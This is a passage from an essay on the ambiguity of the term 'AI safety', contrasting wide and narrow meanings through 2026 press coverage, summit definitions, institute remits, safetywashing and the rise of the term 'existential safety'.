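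The guide also uses the wide meaning, since its title places all these factions in one "AI safety debate". Writers seem to use the phrase widely for the subject as a whole and narrowly for one side of the debate. Other reporting from 2026 fits this pattern. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that "AI safety advocates" were paying popular YouTube presenters to warn of superintelligence. All the videos on the channel of one such group, ControlAI, had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. Many people may therefore first hear about AI safety from a video on how AI could kill them. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes the summer's policy dispute as a clash between slowing down to keep control of AI and speeding up to beat China, and safety in that dispute mostly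 means keeping control.

This is a small sample of journalism and commentary, and only the radio guide dates from the autumn. As Krueger notes, the wide meaning also survives in the International AI Safety Report, which covers more than the risk of extinction. Still, when American journalists write about "safety people" in AI, they now usually mean people who fear catastrophe.

The narrow meaning has not kept AI safety out of party politics, though Albergotti hoped it would. After Coxon resigned, the Defense Department promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post. Including bias in AI safety made it an easy target for the American right in 2024, but concern about extinction also drew attacks once it threatened to slow the industry down.

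### Width and unstated scope

Much of the vagueness of "AI safety" comes from people not saying what they mean by it, rather than from the width of its meaning. If everyone stated their meaning, a buyer could see that one supplier's "safety score" covers offensive language and another's covers hacking. Fearnley and Habli think safety would mean nothing in practice if it included everything. They ask for this kind of openness, without asking everybody to adopt one definition.

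But a published definition helps only if people read it. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a wide definition of safety and explained that it was leaving bias to other bodies. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute still complained, on the same web page as Tasioulas, that the summit had defined safety "narrowly". Tasioulas had looked at the declaration's list of values and Mittelstadt at the agenda, and the word "safety" in the title did not make clear which to go by.

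Competition for money and attention would remain even if everyone were explicit about what they meant. An institute with ten testers and a remit that runs from pathogens to loan decisions has to choose what to work on, and some of its choices will disappoint people who work on extinction risks, which is a real disadvantage of a wide meaning. A narrow remit moves the choice to the minister who draws it up, and the people who lose may never get a hearing. Which is better depends on whether the institute or the minister is likelier to rank the harms well, and critics of the wide meaning seldom discuss this.

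Safetywashing would also remain, because a company can be open about which test it used and still present a gain in accuracy as a gain in safety. Ren and colleagues propose that the makers of new safety tests publish how closely scores correlate with general ability. This figure matters as much under a narrow definition of safety as under a wide one, because some of the tests that correlate most closely with ability are alignment tests.

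Krueger is right that the 2015 broadening hid the concern with extinction, and the term "existential safety" fixed that by putting the scope into the name. But people shorten long names. If journalists and researchers drop "existential", as many already have, the ambiguity returns, and this time listeners will overlook people who work on bias or privacy.
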